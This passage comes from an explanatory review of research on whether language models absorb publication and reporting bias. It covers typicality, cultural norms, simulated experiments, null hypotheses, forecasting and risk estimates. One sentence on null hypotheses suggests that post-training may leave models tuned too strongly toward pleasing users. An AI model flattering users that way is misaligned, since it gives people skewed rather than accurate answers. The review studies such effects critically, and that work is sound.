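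GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 3 model in the test behaved this way, but Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, did not. Its picks rose to 54.2 when long hours were best, and also rose slightly, to 46.9, when short hours were best.

The drift probably comes from a general tendency that the models could have learned from people's writing or from post-training. Nobody had written about glubbing before, so a gap in the corpus on that subject can't explain the drift, and neither can the dominance of text from certain countries, at least not directly. Sivaprasad and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 1,200 people saw similar figures and grades for an activity called "flubbing", and the first number that came to their minds also moved towards the ideal.

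A model's ideals presumably come partly from what people recommend in text, so selective writing could still affect which way the model drifts on real topics. The experiment shows that ideals can influence which case a model picks as typical, but it does not test where those ideals come from.

A separate test used descriptions instead of numbers. GPT-4 rated six examples of each of eight things, such as a dog, a hospital and a high-school teacher, on a scale from 0 to 7. One teacher captivated her students and had almost single-handedly raised their test scores. GPT-4 gave her 1.0 for being average but 6.5 for being a prototypical teacher. Another, who basically knew her material but was boring to listen to, got 4.5 on both. A user who asks for a typical example may therefore get an exemplary one. The wording may partly explain the first teacher's scores, because "prototypical" can suggest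 a model to follow as well as an ordinary case.

### Agreeing with a statement and predicting agreement

A model can also fail to separate its own answer from its estimate of what other people think. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with short statements and whether most other people would. The study used 4,407 statements, and each person rated 50 of them.

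People's answers to these questions can differ. For example, 86% of those who saw the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country" agreed with it, and 95% expected others to agree. The models gave the same answer to both questions about 90% of the time on average, and the exceptions were mostly sayings. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, disagreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree, as 12 of the 21 people who rated it did.

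Nguyen and colleagues gave each respondent a single score based on how often they agreed with the majority and how often they predicted the majority correctly. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. But a model loses points for disagreeing with the majority even when it predicts the majority correctly, so a low score does not necessarily mean that it is bad at judging what is normal.

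Many models also gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, even for statements that divided people. Nguyen and colleagues think this is probably because post-training teaches models to settle on a single answer that earns a high reward. Their method may also have contributed, because they took each model's answer from the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no", without any intermediate reasoning about the difference between the two questions.

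One result fits the selective-writing explanation better. People found plain statements more commonsensical than figures of speech, but Gemini Pro 1.0 did the opposite, favouring lines such as "The clash of ideas brings forth the spark of truth" over statements like "A person doesn't want a low paying job". People often repeat sayings in print but seldom write down such plain statements. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemini's training text may have contained too many figures of speech, but the other large commercial models they examined closely did not show this reversal, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

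All the statements were in English, and the people came from one online platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk. "Most people" in this study therefore means most people in that group. A model could disagree with them and still be right about people elsewhere.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

What people consider normal varies from place to place, and newer models seem to underestimate how much. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants had rated how appropriate each of 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, was in each of ten situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average ratings in each society.

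They measured differences between societies by the standard deviation of the average ratings. The table gives the models' differences as a share of the survey's. It also gives the average correlation across societies between the models' ratings and the survey's, where 1 would mean that a model matched the pattern of differences exactly and 0 that its ratings were unrelated to the survey's.

| Model | Differences between societies, as a share of those in the survey | Correlation with the survey | Average rating compared with the survey |
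|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.32 lower |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.64 lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.19 lower |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.44 lower |

Random error in the survey accounts for little of this. After a correction for it, the models still showed only 47% to 54% of the real variation. The samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of participants were students. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about students specifically, it matched the students' own ratings hardly any better.

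Prompt wording is not the main cause either. The models also understated the differences when the researchers asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was or used a scale from 0 to 100. Asking in the local language helped more, removing 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model, but some of the added variation was wrong. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the models reproduced that difference in English or Arabic.

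The evidence is clearer that some countries dominate when a question doesn't name a place. Three of the four models gave ratings closer to their own estimates for the United States than to those for any other society, and for the fourth, the United States came second. But when the ratings were compared with what people had said in the survey, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. A user who asks whether something is normal without saying where may therefore get an answer based on a somewhat inaccurate picture of American norms.

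The models were also more accurate about richer, more developed societies. Most of this difference disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues controlled for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied, so the amount of text about each country may not explain it.

Post-training could also make societies look too similar. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes work by Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), who found that alignment reduced conceptual diversity in simulated groups of people. But variation among individuals differs from variation between societies. Within each society, the four models in the norms study spread their ratings across situations more widely than people did, so they were not simply avoiding extreme numbers. The norms study did not compare models before and after post-training.

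All four models rated the behaviours as less acceptable than the participants did. This could be because people mostly write about everyday behaviour when they object to it. It could also be because students are more tolerant than the general public, or because post-training makes models cautious. The survey measured approval, so it can't show whether the models can accurately estimate how often people do these things.

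The study's best evidence for selective writing comes from comparing behaviours. The models were much better at telling which societies accept kissing and flirting than which accept talking or reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, their accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often people gave vulgarity as the main objection. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that writers may discuss cultural differences over vulgar behaviour more openly than other cultural differences.

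The models' accuracy was almost unrelated to how inconsiderate people found a behaviour. People complain about inconsiderate behaviour all the time, so this suggests that text about broken rules is not enough to teach a model these differences. Perhaps a model can learn from complaints that a rule exists, but needs explicit comparisons between countries to learn where the rule is stricter. Travel writers have a reason to explain where couples should not kiss in public, but little reason to explain where people can read a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues did not count how often texts make such comparisons, so this explanation is untested.

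## Predicting research results when null results are missing

A model that relied on published papers to estimate how often experiments succeed would guess far too high. In psychology, for example, standard papers report positive results more than twice as often as registered reports. Researchers have looked for this optimism by having models simulate experiment participants, propose and rate hypotheses, and forecast results. Only forecasting tests a model's expectations directly, and there is less evidence from it.

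### Simulated participants

Researchers can simulate an experiment by describing it to a model and asking it many times to answer as a participant would. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, did this for 156 experiments from leading social science journals, using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, the simulated participants reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. They did worse on topics such as race, gender and ethics. The simulated effects were about two to three times as large as those in people.

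When the original study had reported a null result, the models produced a significant one 68% to 83% of the time, about as often as they reproduced the effects that original studies did find. At these rates, a significant result from simulated participants is hardly any evidence that the human study found one too. The comparison is rough, because an effect counted as reproduced only if it also pointed in the original direction.

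*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of such simulations, describes similar overestimates of effect sizes in another set of 70 preregistered survey experiments.

Publication bias could produce this pattern, because a model that had mostly read about interventions that worked might answer as if every intervention works. But small studies often miss real effects, so some of the effects that the models predicted and the original studies didn't find may be real. The pattern could also have a cause unrelated to what journals publish.

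### Answers that vary too little

Researchers usually report the size of an effect relative to how much people's answers vary:

standardised effect = (average with the treatment − average without it) / standard deviation

Suppose a treatment raises people's answers by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and the answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. The standardised effect is 0.13. With 100 people in each group, the difference is 0.9 standard errors from zero, which is a null result. Now suppose a model's answers shift by the same 0.2 points but vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standardised effect triples to 0.4, and the difference is 2.8 standard errors from zero. The result is now significant, only because the model's answers vary too little.

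Cui and colleagues used a different measure, Fisher's z, which responds to variation in almost the same way when effects are small. If simulated answers varied a half to a third as much as people's, that alone would account for effects two to three times as large. Cui and colleagues raise this possibility and note that the models' results had narrower margins of error.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested the explanation by changing the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At the two lowest settings, standardised effects exceeded 4 in 12 cases, and the largest was 21.6. No effect in the human studies they used for comparison exceeded 2. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied and, in most studies, the effects smaller. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished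 diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, had already found an extreme form of the problem in GPT-3.5, which answered some questions almost identically every time.

The two versions of an experiment always differ in wording, and a model's average answer may shift slightly with the words. If its answers hardly vary, even a trivial shift will be statistically significant, although low variation can't make a difference of exactly zero significant more often than chance would. Comparing the raw differences, in points on the scale, would help separate the explanations. If models exaggerate those too, low variation can't be the only explanation.

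The inflation also depends heavily on the model. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) simulated 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with a credibility label and some without. The labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, and 16.8% in those of a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters. This is only one experiment, but it shows that a recent model can come close to the human effect size without special training for the task.

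### Findings that failed with people

Studies that originally found null results are an awkward test of publication bias, because the models could have read about them too. Findings that journals published as successes but that later failed to replicate are more useful, because a model that had only absorbed the published claims should still repeat those claims.

Saynova and colleagues took 14 such tests from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology studies, mostly with larger samples. Nine of the 14 findings had held up with people and five had not. Four models each produced 1,000 simulated responses per study. The table gives the results at a temperature of 1.0, calculated from the paper's accuracy scores. The totals differ because the researchers dropped a study when a model refused to answer or gave too many unusable answers.

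| Model | Reproduced findings that had held up with people | Reproduced findings that had failed with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Half | None |
| Qwen 2 7B | 3 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 of 7 | 1 of 4 |

The three smaller models rarely reproduced a failed finding, whereas they would have done so often if they had simply absorbed the literature. GPT-4o reproduced three of four, but only one of three at a temperature of 0.5. With so few studies, one different result would substantially change the rate for any of these models.

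The scoring method could also explain the smaller models' good record. When a model's answers varied too little to calculate an effect, Saynova and colleagues counted this as a failure to reproduce the finding. A program that always gave the same answer would therefore reproduce no findings, true or false. Llama and Qwen missed at least half of the findings that had held up, so their results are weak evidence that a model can tell true findings from false ones. Mistral's results are better evidence. However, Many Labs 2 appeared in 2018, so all four models' training data may have included reports of which studies failed.

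### Betting on no effect

Scientists also decide which effects to look for, and models increasingly help them do it. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the hypotheses of human authors with those of 26 models. They started from 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before journal review), mostly in biology and medicine. For each paper, a model extracted the background, the open question and the authors' hypotheses. The 26 models then saw only the background and the question, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

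Bao and colleagues counted *substantive null hypotheses*, in which the researcher predicts no effect. They excluded the formal "no difference" statement that accompanies almost any statistical test. One team, for example, predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not change how they felt about the opposing party, reasoning that those feelings rest on stable identities. Given the same question, GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would make people warmer towards the other side, and o3 predicted that it would help with weak partisans and backfire with strong ones.

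Human authors proposed a null in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. The table shows some results for a sample of 10,000 papers, in which the human rate was slightly higher.

| Source | Papers with a null hypothesis, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Human authors | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 2 |
| o1 | 1 |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, with web search | 1 |

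Giving the models the paper's introduction and its review of earlier work made no consistent difference. The gap also appeared with 10,000 journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint, so the models' memory of the papers is unlikely to explain the gap.

In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null, none of the 26 models did. Where at least one model proposed a null, the authors had done so about 4% of the time. These figures imply that at least one model proposed a null for roughly 2% of papers, more than the authors did. So the models as a group do propose nulls, but mostly for different questions than the authors did.

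Rarely proposing a null result is also different from expecting too many successes. Human authors predict an effect more than 99% of the time, and presumably many know they will often be wrong. The comparison between people and models is uneven, since the authors could draw on experience and preliminary results that the models' prompts don't contain. Some may have rewritten their hypotheses after seeing the data.

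The wording of the request is another problem, because Bao and colleagues asked the models for "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses. Null results are hard to publish, so a model that accounted for this would avoid proposing them, even when it would otherwise predict one. Its answers would then reflect accurate information about what journals publish, rather than a false estimate of how often effects occur. Repeating the test without the word "publishable" would show how much of the gap depends on it.

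### Why models avoid null hypotheses

Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias as one possible cause. Researchers rarely publish null results, so they are rare in training data, and training may weaken rare patterns further. Post-training may also leave models tuned too strongly toward pleasing users, and a prediction of no effect may look unhelpful.

To separate these explanations, Bao and colleagues compared three *base models*, which have had only pretraining, with versions that were also trained to follow instructions. If this post-training were the main cause, the base models should propose many more nulls. The instruction-trained version of Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer nulls than its base model, and that of Ministral-3B proposed 91% fewer, but that of OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. The researchers conclude that there is no consistent pattern.

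That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't favour the training data as the explanation either. In two of the three pairs, most of the nulls disappeared after pretraining had finished. Llama 3.1 8B also proposed a null about 16 times as often as GPT-4o, even though all the models learned from much the same scientific literature. That shared literature could make every model's rate low, but it can't easily explain such large differences between models.

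Language models trained on papers that leave out null results could also lead new papers to leave them out. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 for any statement of no effect. On average, 74% of the medical abstracts and 77% of the social science ones had none. This share had been falling, but it rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, especially in medicine.

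The timing suggests that AI may have played a part, but the count can't show which papers used AI or why their abstracts changed. Polishing by a model does not seem to be enough to cause the change, because when Bao and colleagues asked a model to polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019 without changing the content, the share of null statements stayed the same. Researchers may have moved towards topics with very large datasets, where null results are naturally rarer.

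### Rating other people's ideas

Bao and colleagues sent each scientist five model-generated hypotheses based on the question in that scientist's own paper, and asked them to rate each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Three models then rated the same hypotheses with the same instructions.

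Scientists gave weak ideas low marks, but the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any of the three qualities. In a separate test on 5,000 research questions, two of the models also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than those of the human authors. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI-written ones an average novelty score of 6.67, compared with 4.36 for the human ones.

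The ratings for probability come closest to measuring optimism about results. On that scale, 5 means a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, so a model that rates nearly everything above 5 expects most hypotheses to be true. Nobody has tested most of these hypotheses, though, so the true rate is unknown and can't be compared with the ratings. The models were more lenient than the experts, who may have been too harsh, especially since they knew the ideas came from AI.

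Training can partly correct this leniency. Bao and colleagues turned Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, into a *reward model*, a program that scores text according to human preferences. They trained it on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. In 67% of new biology pairs, it picked the hypothesis that the scientist considered more probable, compared with 55% for the best existing reward model and 50% for guessing.

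The improvement over ordinary models was smaller when those models compared two hypotheses directly instead of scoring each one separately. The best of these reached 61%, although their choices changed when the researchers rephrased the question. Independent reviewers of the same conference papers agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better, but they were judging whole papers rather than hypotheses.

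This shows that a model can learn more discriminating judgment from ratings, even if the literature it read was skewed. But the reward model learned to predict scientists' opinions, which come partly from the same literature. The scientists were also more willing to pursue ideas they thought likely to be true than ideas they found novel. A tool trained on their ratings could therefore keep steering research away from long shots.

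### Forecasting experiments

In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to predict the results of a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effect sizes, about the same as the 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

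A correlation measures whether forecasts rise and fall with the results, so it can't detect a constant exaggeration. If GPT-4 had predicted every effect to be three times its true size, the correlation would have been 1. A model could therefore be very good at predicting which of several treatments will work best and still overestimate all their effects.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models and human experts predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts wrote 405 questions based on papers published after March 2025, later than the models' training data. Each question describes an experiment and what the researchers measured, and asks for the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. The 15 models each answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts answered about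 20% correctly.

The experts were much better than the models at recognising which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as they rated outcomes more feasible to predict without running the experiment. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their feasibility or confidence ratings. This difference matters more than average accuracy when deciding which experiments to skip. Experts can save real work by identifying the questions they get right 80% of the time, while models save very little because their ratings don't identify their good forecasts.

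The models tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and stronger ones have appeared since. Poor calibration also doesn't necessarily mean optimism. A wrong answer in *SciPredict* may overstate an effect, understate it or name the wrong molecule, and each of these errors lowers overall accuracy by the same amount.

The questions are also limited as a test for publication bias because they all come from papers that researchers chose to write. Experiments that produced nothing worth reporting are missing from the test for the same reason they are missing from the training text. A model that always expected an interesting result would be right more often on this test than in a laboratory. To detect a model that expects too many interesting results, a test has to start from a list of experiments drawn up before the results were known.

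### A test on clinical trials

Registries of clinical trials provide such a list. Lee proposed taking 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, and giving several models only the information available at the start, such as the drug, the disease and the design. Each model would estimate each trial's chance of success, and researchers would compare the estimates with the results. Lee predicted that models would overestimate the chances of trials that failed, but did not run the experiment.

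The choice of measure would matter a great deal. Lee's main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. AUC depends only on how the estimates are ranked, so, like a correlation, it can miss overall optimism. Suppose 30% of trials succeed, and a model gives 90% to every success and 70% to every failure. Its AUC is 1, the maximum, but its average estimate is 76%, more than twice the true rate. The simplest test of optimism is to compare the average estimate with the share of trials that succeeded.

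Lee would also look at the estimates for failed trials alone, but these can't settle the question by themselves, because a well-calibrated forecaster who gave every trial a 30% chance of success would give the failures 30% too. The trials would also have to end after the models' training data does, or the models might remember the results. And if "completed" leaves out trials that sponsors stopped early, the sample would be missing many failures too.

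A model could be optimistic because post-training rewarded encouraging answers, so even a clear finding of optimism would not prove that publication bias caused it. Lee suggests two ways to investigate the cause. One is to check whether models make larger errors in medical fields where published papers exaggerate success more. The other is to repeat the forecasts while showing the models different records of related trials: none, successes only, failures only, both, or both with the failures sorted by cause. Lee expects that showing only successes will make the forecasts worse. If it does, that would be fairly direct evidence that a one-sided record can skew a model's judgment, although reading a few records before answering is different from learning from millions of papers in training.

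Models may also be less likely to misjudge drug trials. Lee cites the finding that more than 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved. People in the industry often repeat figures like this, so a model could learn the base rate directly even if the papers it was trained on mostly reported successes. Accurate predictions about drug trials would therefore not show that models are well calibrated about experiments whose failure rate nobody has published.

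### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to measure how much the literature could mislead an "AI scientist", a system that searches papers, proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and reviews its own results. Chauhan defines the *null result gap* as the difference between two shares:

gap = share of published hypotheses that papers present as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true or replicate

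For psychology, Chauhan assumes that papers present 92% of their hypotheses as successful, and compares this with a project in which about 36% of 100 studies replicated. The gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Rougher estimates put the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

The weakest step is treating a replication rate as the share of true claims. A replication can miss a real effect, just as an original study can. Suppose that it detects a true effect with probability w, and that a false claim appears to replicate 2.5% of the time by chance. If a share t of the claims are true, the expected replication rate is

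t × w + (1 − t) × 0.025

The table shows what a replication rate of 36% would imply for different values of w.

| Chance of detecting a true effect | Share of claims that are true | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 43% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 71% | 0.21 |
| 40% | 89% | 0.03 |

The same replication rate can therefore occur with a large gap or almost none. Van Zwet and colleagues' estimates also suggest that replication rates understate how many claims get the direction of the effect right.

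The studies that people choose to repeat may not represent the literature either. The drug discovery estimate draws on an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark studies, which succeeded for 11 of them, and landmark studies are by definition unusual. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues let a betting market help choose which studies to repeat. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it does not produce a random sample. Chauhan acknowledges that the three fields do not represent science as a whole, and calls the figures order-of-magnitude estimates.

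A deeper problem is that the gap, despite its name, measures how many published claims are wrong, not how many null results are missing. Both shares cover only published hypotheses. Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, 300 of them true, and every test gives the right answer. Researchers publish the 300 successes and none of the 700 null results. Both shares are then 100%, so the gap is zero. Yet someone who learned the success rate from this literature would put it at 100% when it is 30%.

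Chauhan then argues that an AI scientist would make the bias worse at three stages: when it retrieves papers, when it summarises them and when it evaluates the resulting ideas. Each stage gets a multiplier, and their product is the *amplification index*:

1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18

These multipliers are assumptions, loosely based on related research. The 1.4 for retrieval comes partly from Franco and colleagues' finding that researchers publish strong results more often than null ones. But that selection happens before a system retrieves anything and is part of what the gap is supposed to capture, so the multiplier risks counting it twice. The 1.2 for evaluation comes partly from evidence that models judging two answers tend to prefer the first one they see, which has no obvious connection with whether a result is positive.

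Chauhan points out that smaller multipliers, such as 1.1 at every stage, still give an index above 1, but this follows from the definition, which doesn't allow multipliers below 1. A system that searched specifically for failed replications might reduce the bias at the retrieval stage, but the index could not reflect it. Chauhan also multiplies the index by the gap for psychology and gets 1.22, although a difference between two shares can't exceed 1. Chauhan says this number is not a probability, but that leaves its meaning unclear.

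Bao and colleagues' simulation of a whole research field is similarly limited because it assumes that full automation would raise the share of hidden null results from 75% to 85%. They present the simulation as an illustration, not as evidence. To measure amplification, researchers would need a topic for which they know all the published results, positive and null. They could then count how many of each kind a system retrieves, mentions in its summary and uses in its conclusions.

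## Estimating danger and the chance of success

Selective writing could make a model overestimate danger or success, depending on which one people write about. A model that relied on incident reports would overestimate how dangerous hospitals are, and one that relied on medical case reports would overestimate patients' chances of survival.

People seem to overestimate dangers they hear about often. *CogBias* (2026) summarises research in which people overestimated memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides, and cites evidence that media coverage contributes. If selective writing affects models in the same way, they should most overestimate the dangers that get the most mentions per occurrence. For example, they should overestimate the frequency of plane crashes more than that of motorcycle crashes, which get far fewer mentions per crash. If a model overestimates everything, or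 only pleasant things, there is probably another cause.

To tell whether a model overestimates or underestimates risk, researchers need the signed error, which is the estimate minus the true rate. Suppose two risks are both 30%, and a model estimates one at 50% and the other at 10%. It is wrong by 20 points on average, but its average signed error is zero. Many studies report only the size of the errors.

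Some comparisons with official rates exist for health, work, crime and company funding, but they are hard to find for two obvious subjects, causes of death and business survival.

### Estimates compared with real statistics

The broadest comparison, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025), reports only the size of the models' errors. It uses ten official US datasets on subjects such as diabetes, arrests and drug use, and scores models from 0, for answers no better than a crude guess, to 100, for answers statistically indistinguishable from the data.

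When models were asked whether a 16-year-old had ever used marijuana, and their probability of answering "yes" was treated as their estimate, the best models averaged 22 on questions with one personal characteristic and 17 on questions with several. When they were asked for the probability directly, the best averages rose to 41 and 33. This supports the earlier point that what a model is likely to write is not the same as its estimate of how often something happens. But even the direct answers were poor. On a set of the harder questions, none of the models did much better than the 46 that a program would score by giving everyone the population average. These scores can't show whether the models overestimated or underestimated how common drug use is.

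Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) did report the direction of models' errors in *OpenEstimate*. They asked models for 178 statistics calculated from records of US health, wages and company funding, such as the average funding of non-tech companies outside the US with more than ten employees. Most of these figures are too specific for anyone to have published. The models gave a probability distribution for each statistic instead of a single number. If the models were well calibrated, the true figure would fall in the lowest quarter of the distribution 25% of the time. It fell there more often for every family of models, so they tended to overestimate. For company funding, they also often gave figures that were much too low.

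Success stories could explain why the models overestimated wages and funding, but the models also overestimated health measurements, including weight and cholesterol. Perhaps people write more about high salaries, large investments and worrying test results. A general tendency of the models to give high numbers would be a simpler explanation.

The company figures also come from PitchBook, a database of mostly firms with outside investors. A model could match these figures perfectly and still be badly wrong about new businesses in general.

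### Simulated depression scores

For mental health, the error has a clear direction. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) asked four low-cost models to fill in a standard depression questionnaire for people described by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. Keough told the models to base their answers on how likely the symptoms were for such a person. Scores range from 0 to 24, and the table compares the models' averages with those in a national US survey.

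| Group | Average in the survey | Average from the models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.5 | 6.6 | +4.1 |
| Women | 3.4 | 7.4 | +4.0 |
| Low income | 4.3 | 9.7 | +5.5 |
| Middle income | 3.1 | 6.3 | +3.2 |
| High income | 2.2 | 5.0 | +2.8 |

Part of the low-income difference arises because the people described were enrolled in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Compared with survey participants who were also enrolled, the models' estimates were 4.2 points too high. The survey data are from 2005 to 2018, and depression has become more common since, but using newer data reduced the differences by only about one point.

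The models also put 18.2% of the simulated people at or above the score at which doctors consider treatment, compared with 7.5% of adults. This comparison is less fair than the averages in the table because half of the simulated people were transgender. Keough left the simulated transgender people out of the averages because the survey does not identify transgender people.

People write about their mood more when it is bad, so severe cases are probably overrepresented in text, and this reporting bias could raise the models' scores. But none of the 14,400 scores reached the severe range. This is only weak evidence against reporting bias, because repeated answers about one short description will vary less than answers from different people.

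The wording of the task is at least as good an explanation. The models were asked for a psychiatric assessment, and people who get one usually have a reason. The models' scores were too high for the general population but too low for a group of patients starting treatment, as one would expect if the scores reflected a mix of people who had come for help and people who had not.

### Disease mentions and disease rates

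Unlike these studies, *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted what the models' training text contained. It measured how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for demographic groups in the Pile, a public corpus. It then tested two families of models trained only on the Pile, Pythia and Mamba, comparing the probability each model gave to sentences such as "asthma patients are usually white in America" when the group changed. For 15 of the diseases, the researchers also had official US rates for most groups.

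The models' rankings of the groups had almost no correlation with the official rates. The rankings usually matched the text better, especially for gender, although larger models followed the text less closely. For race and ethnicity, the top-ranked group often differed between the models and the text.

The test sentences are about who makes up most of the patients, but the official figures show how common the disease is within each group. White Americans are so numerous that they can be the majority of patients even if Indigenous Americans have the highest rate, so a model that completed the sentence correctly could get a poor score. The text counts are not rates either, since larger groups tend to get more mentions, and searches for "white" also find white blood cells. Because the study compares groups within each disease, it can't show whether a model exaggerates how common the disease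 is.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* compares the demographics of patients in medical teaching cases written by three Chinese models with the equivalent national figures. In the cases from Baidu's model Ernie, 79.2% of patients with high blood pressure were men, compared with 42.4% of such patients nationally. Teaching cases in the training text might have the same imbalance, but we can't tell from this result alone.

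Even with good counts, the effect of mentions is hard to separate from that of actual rates, because doctors write more about diseases they see more often. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports that diagnostic accuracy was about 16 percentage points lower for the very rarest diseases than for other rare diseases. Comparing only diseases with the same number of cases in the test collection reduced the gap to about 15 points. This suggests that how much people write doesn't fully explain the gap, but the number of cases in one collection is only a rough guide to how often a disease appears in a model's training text.

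### Forecasts that lean towards "yes"

Forecasting questions also show whether a model's estimates are too high or too low, because the outcomes eventually become known. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. On average, GPT-4o's probabilities of "yes" were 12 percentage points too high, Claude Sonnet's were 7 points too high and Gemini 1.5 Pro's were 14. The models may have known some of the answers from training, which would make these errors smaller than those in real forecasts.

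The models expected too many events to happen, but they were not necessarily optimistic, since "yes" could mean that regulators would approve a vaccine or that a war would start. Selective writing could explain this, because people write about coups that happen and rarely about ones that don't.

A model that was merely unsure could make the same error. If 35% of the questions resolve "yes", a model that answers 50% every time will be 15 points too high on average. Spiro found that events that the models rated near 50% likely usually happened less than half the time, which fits uncertainty and selective writing equally well.

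A habit of agreeing with the question seems less likely to be the cause. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". It also cites a 2025 study by Daniel Braun in which models leaned towards "no" in English. All three of Spiro's models erred towards "yes", although their task was to give a number rather than answer yes or no.

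The errors also varied by topic. The table shows the average error in percentage points for the models and for Metaculus users. The Metaculus figures cover only questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Topic | Models | Metaculus users | Questions before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +25 | +25 | 16 |
| Society | +17 | +13 | 31 |
| Health | +12 | −2 | 34 |
| Economics | +8 | 0 | 20 |
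| Geopolitics | +7 | +7 | 90 |

Spiro concludes from this similarity that the models learned people's biases from their training data. But both columns measure errors against largely the same outcomes. If several promising technologies happened to miss their deadlines, people and models would both look overconfident even if they had nothing else in common. With only 16 technology questions, a few unexpected misses would be enough to produce this effect. The correlation between the two columns is 0.87, but with five topics it falls just short of statistical significance.

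Forecasting questions are a selective sample, because people write them about events that seem both uncertain and interesting. Spiro also kept only questions with at least 20 forecasters. People rarely ask Metaculus whether an ordinary bridge will stay open next week. A threatened strike might well prompt a question, and if most threatened strikes never happen, most of those questions will resolve "no". A model could know how often strikes happen without knowing how often questions about them resolve "yes". Errors on these questions are therefore weak evidence about a model's estimates of everyday risks.

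### A test of optimism without outcomes

Many everyday predictions never get checked. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to detect optimism in such cases by asking about the same outcome in two ways. They wrote 60 scenarios about exams, small businesses, health habits and similar subjects, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. In one scenario, a clothing shop considers selling online. The model estimates the chance that online sales will become profitable, and then the chance that they won't. The two answers should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama define

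Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

and treat a positive result as optimism. By this measure, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic.

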